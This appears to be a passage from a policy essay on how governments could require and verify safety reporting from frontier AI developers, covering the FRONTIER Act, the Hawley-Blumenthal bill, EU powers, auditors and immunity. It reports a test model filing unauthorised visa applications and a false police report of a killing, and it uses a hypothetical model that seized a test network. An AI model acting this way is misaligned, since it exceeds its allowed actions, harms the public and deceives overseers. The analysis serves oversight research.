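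CNA (2026) reported that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are in place.

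These dates don't change where the reports go. Officials will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will learn the auditor's findings only if somebody tells them. A board that reads about a dangerous result may well tell officials, but it also has to consider how doing so could affect the launch.

Some officials want more than this. Scott Kupor is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced on 4 October. He suggested that auditors could report to boards, with the government still able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. "We’re not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials would need access to the audits or the models to verify compliance, and the Accord doesn't provide access to either.

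The Force has already told companies that reporting incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. It made the statement after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody processed the applications. The model had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

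Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the Force, demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic, and the administration warned that it would not tolerate late reports. But the statement specified no penalties. Anthropic itself had told the government about the incidents, so another company might conclude that it would probably be publicly rebuked if it reported its own.

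The Force's charter includes studying whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. All three are incidents, so a recommendation limited to them would not cover a model that did alarmingly well on a biology test but harmed nobody. The Force's report is due on 1 February 2027 if its 120 days run from the announcement.

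### Three proposals in Congress

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive reports. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What reaches the government |
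|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports within 72 hours; risk assessments and their results by the time of deployment |
| Large | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Registration; annual audit reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
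| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Reports from an independent verifier at least every six months |

The register would list developers rather than models. Each large developer would name its owners and three contacts, renew its entry every year and pay a fee. Operating without a current entry would cost $10,000 a day, a trivial amount for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

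Developers would publish their risk assessments when they deployed a model. They could redact sensitive parts but would have to send Commerce a complete copy. If, for security reasons, they offered the model only to partners under a confidentiality agreement, they could delay publication but would still have to send Commerce the report by the time the partners got access.

The annual audit would check whether a large developer followed its own safety framework. For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the framework was good enough. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* that licensing verifiers lets methods improve without Congress writing detailed technical standards into law.

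The verifier also comes closest to giving the government early warning. It would have seven days to tell Commerce if new capabilities made its previous approval invalid, and 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier had decided that its approval of Astra was invalid on 7 August, when OpenAI announced its suspicion. Under the seven-day deadline, its report would have been due on 14 August, 20 days before release. OpenAI's own risk assessment would not have been due until release day.

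Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier and therefore no such warning. Commerce could also raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, and could not add a dangerous model below it. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models would fall outside the law.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties in these areas. Its main targets are the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Blocking state duties would spare companies from filing several reports on one event, but if Commerce neglected the reports, states could not impose their own duties in response.

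#### The draft it came from

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That 269-page discussion draft also covered subjects such as the workforce and research. It gave developers 15 days to report an incident and decided which of them had to comply by revenue alone, so a well-funded company with nothing on sale could have trained a frontier model without having to report anything. The FRONTIER Act fixed both problems but dropped the draft's whistleblower protections.

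#### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much more demanding system in September 2025. Developers would have to give an Energy Department programme detailed information on an advanced model, including its training data, weights and architecture, before deploying it. The programme would study dangers such as weaponisation and loss of control, and within 360 days Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight.

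*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) gives one writer's personal view, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The writer supports the bill but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. Of the three proposals, this bill would give officials the most information before release, but it would also create the collection that would be most dangerous if stolen, even though officials can test a model without holding its weights.

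#### Where they stand

Congress has passed none of the three. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Congress was still considering it in late October, according to Crowell & Moring. The older draft has served mainly as a source for the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, like the Moran bill, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them.

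### The European power to ask

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can already be fined for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. When the Commission demands documents from a developer, its request must explain the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of these fines. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards.

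If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Refusing access can bring the same fine as a misleading answer.

The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone in the four months since its power to fine took effect. This is unsurprising, because it must first send a company its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. Requests for information can stay confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the Commission has made them. The power to request information may also work without formal use, since a company has less reason to refuse an informal question if it knows the Commission can insist on an answer.

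### Protecting a company that reports

A company will be more candid if it knows who will read its report and what they may do with it. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets, confidential business information and classified material. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can face prosecution.

The FRONTIER Act would add an explicit exemption from public requests, but only for material from the independent verifiers. Incident reports and the quarterly risk summaries fall under a different part of the bill, which limits access to officials who need to know but does not exempt them from public requests. Developers would have to rely on the general exemptions for these documents and perhaps defend them in court, so Congress should extend the new exemption to all confidential reports. The public could still judge the system from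 the annual incident statistics that the bill already requires from 2028.

A recipient can keep a report secret and still use it against the sender. The Moran bill would bar most such use, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and could sue over violations. More enforcers make it less likely that a violation goes unpunished, but a cautious lawyer might tell a client to write as little as possible because dozens of prosecutors could read the report.

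The bill offers developers some protection against arbitrary shutdowns. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. The commerce secretary would have to give the basis for an order and, if the company asked for a hearing, defend it there. But a provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a court normally could not review it before a final order, so an 18-day suspension like Fable 5's could end without judicial review.

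#### Sharing with competitors

Antitrust law is a problem mainly when competitors talk to one another. A company that reports to the government on its own makes no agreement with a rival, but the Accord's signatories will meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

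The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a useful model because it protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats while keeping price-fixing illegal. A similar rule for AI could protect the exchange of information about dangerous capabilities, test methods and safeguards, but not about prices or release plans. If defenders needed several companies to postpone releasing similar models, the government could ask each company separately, so that they would not have to agree on a delay among themselves.

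Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule would give developers another reason to share, because a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. Suppose four companies each know of a different jailbreak that works on all their models. By revealing its own, each company learns about the other three. Without the rule, a company could learn about those three while keeping its own secret.

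If only companies that share information can receive it, a company might contribute something worthless to qualify, so somebody has to judge the contributions. Applying this rule strictly would also be dangerous in an emergency, because a jailbreak that works on the model of a company that shared nothing still puts the public at risk. Urgent warnings should go to every developer, while detailed test methods and threat briefings could be reserved for those that contribute.

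### Checking what developers report

Suppose a company called Example Labs wants to launch a model called Dunlin 4 on time. Without safeguards, the model took over the test network in 7 of 20 attempts, but the company reports only one takeover.

An outside auditor could find the other six in the test logs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have access to all the records it reasonably needed, and it could not have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depended on the result. But the developer would choose the auditor and could hire a more agreeable one the next year.

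Economists tested a remedy for this problem with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring pollution is simpler than judging a safety framework, but the temptation to please the client is similar. A government could collect audit fees from AI developers and assign the auditors itself.

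The FRONTIER Act would at least stop a developer from editing the independent verifier's findings before the Commerce Department receives them, because the report would go to both at the same time. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval.

**Embedded evaluators** work inside a company for months, with access to its models and staff. One at Example Labs might have watched the original test, which would have made it hard for the company to hide. Embedded evaluators can also see models that are never released. But they may come to identify with their colleagues, and they lose their access if the company ends the arrangement. They should be employed by someone other than the company, move between companies regularly and be free to contact the government without the company's permission.

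**Government retesting** doesn't depend on the company's records. If officials repeated the test on Dunlin 4 and got 7 takeovers in 20 attempts, compared with the reported 1, chance would be a poor explanation. A gap that large in that direction would occur only about 2% of the time if the true success rate were the same in both tests. But the officials might just have used better prompts, so they would still need the logs to tell whether Example Labs had lied.

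CAISI would not have the resources to repeat every test, but random checks can deter a company from filing many false reports. If officials retested one report in five and always recognised a false one, a company that filed ten false reports would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 20% for a company that filed only one.

Employees may know about a result that never appeared in a report or an audit. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but Commerce would have to review only reports from developers, and the bill would not protect employees from dismissal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would help to provide that protection. The law should also make clear that a confidentiality agreement cannot stop someone from telling the reporting office about a dangerous result.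 Employees can be mistaken, so the office should treat a tip as a reason to check, and it should keep the employee's name from the company as far as it can.

**Penalties for false statements** apply even to some voluntary reports. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully tells a federal agency a material lie can go to prison for up to five years. But a company that leaves out a bad result may escape these penalties if no law requires it to mention that result. A mandatory form with a question about every relevant test would make such omissions much harder to defend.

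The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers the report that a developer publishes at deployment, with an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith, but not incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use. The general criminal law would still apply to false statements in those documents, but prosecutors would have to prove intent to a jury, so a civil penalty would be easier to use.

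### Immunity and enforcement

Immunity encourages companies to report, but it can also weaken the penalties that deter them from hiding results. If Example Labs could never be penalized for anything it reported, it could describe Dunlin 4's abilities in full, release the model without working safeguards and claim immunity because it had reported them. If it had no immunity, its lawyers might advise it not to run tests that might produce worrying results.

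American aviation has used a compromise for decades. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver gives pilots a good reason to report honest mistakes quickly, but it does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

The same limits could work for AI developers, although they have far more money at stake than a pilot and are so few that removing a name from a report rarely hides who sent it. A developer should not be fined for an event or result that it reports promptly and honestly, but a false, late or selective report should get no protection. Officials should always be free to warn people, repeat a test or restrict a model that is about to cause severe harm, because these steps protect the public rather than punish the developer.

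Evidence that officials find after reading a report is harder to deal with. If the law excluded anything the report had led them to, a company could mention every problem it had and then argue that the whole investigation was tainted. If the law excluded only the report itself, officials could use it to find the same facts in the company's files the next day. A workable middle course would let officials use those files to prove concealment, recklessness or another company's wrongdoing, but not to punish a company that reported honestly for the problem it had disclosed.

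Under such a rule, if Example Labs reported all seven takeovers on time, officials could ask it to postpone the launch until the filter worked, but could not fine it for the test results. If it reported only one and an auditor found the other six, it should face both the delay and a fine.
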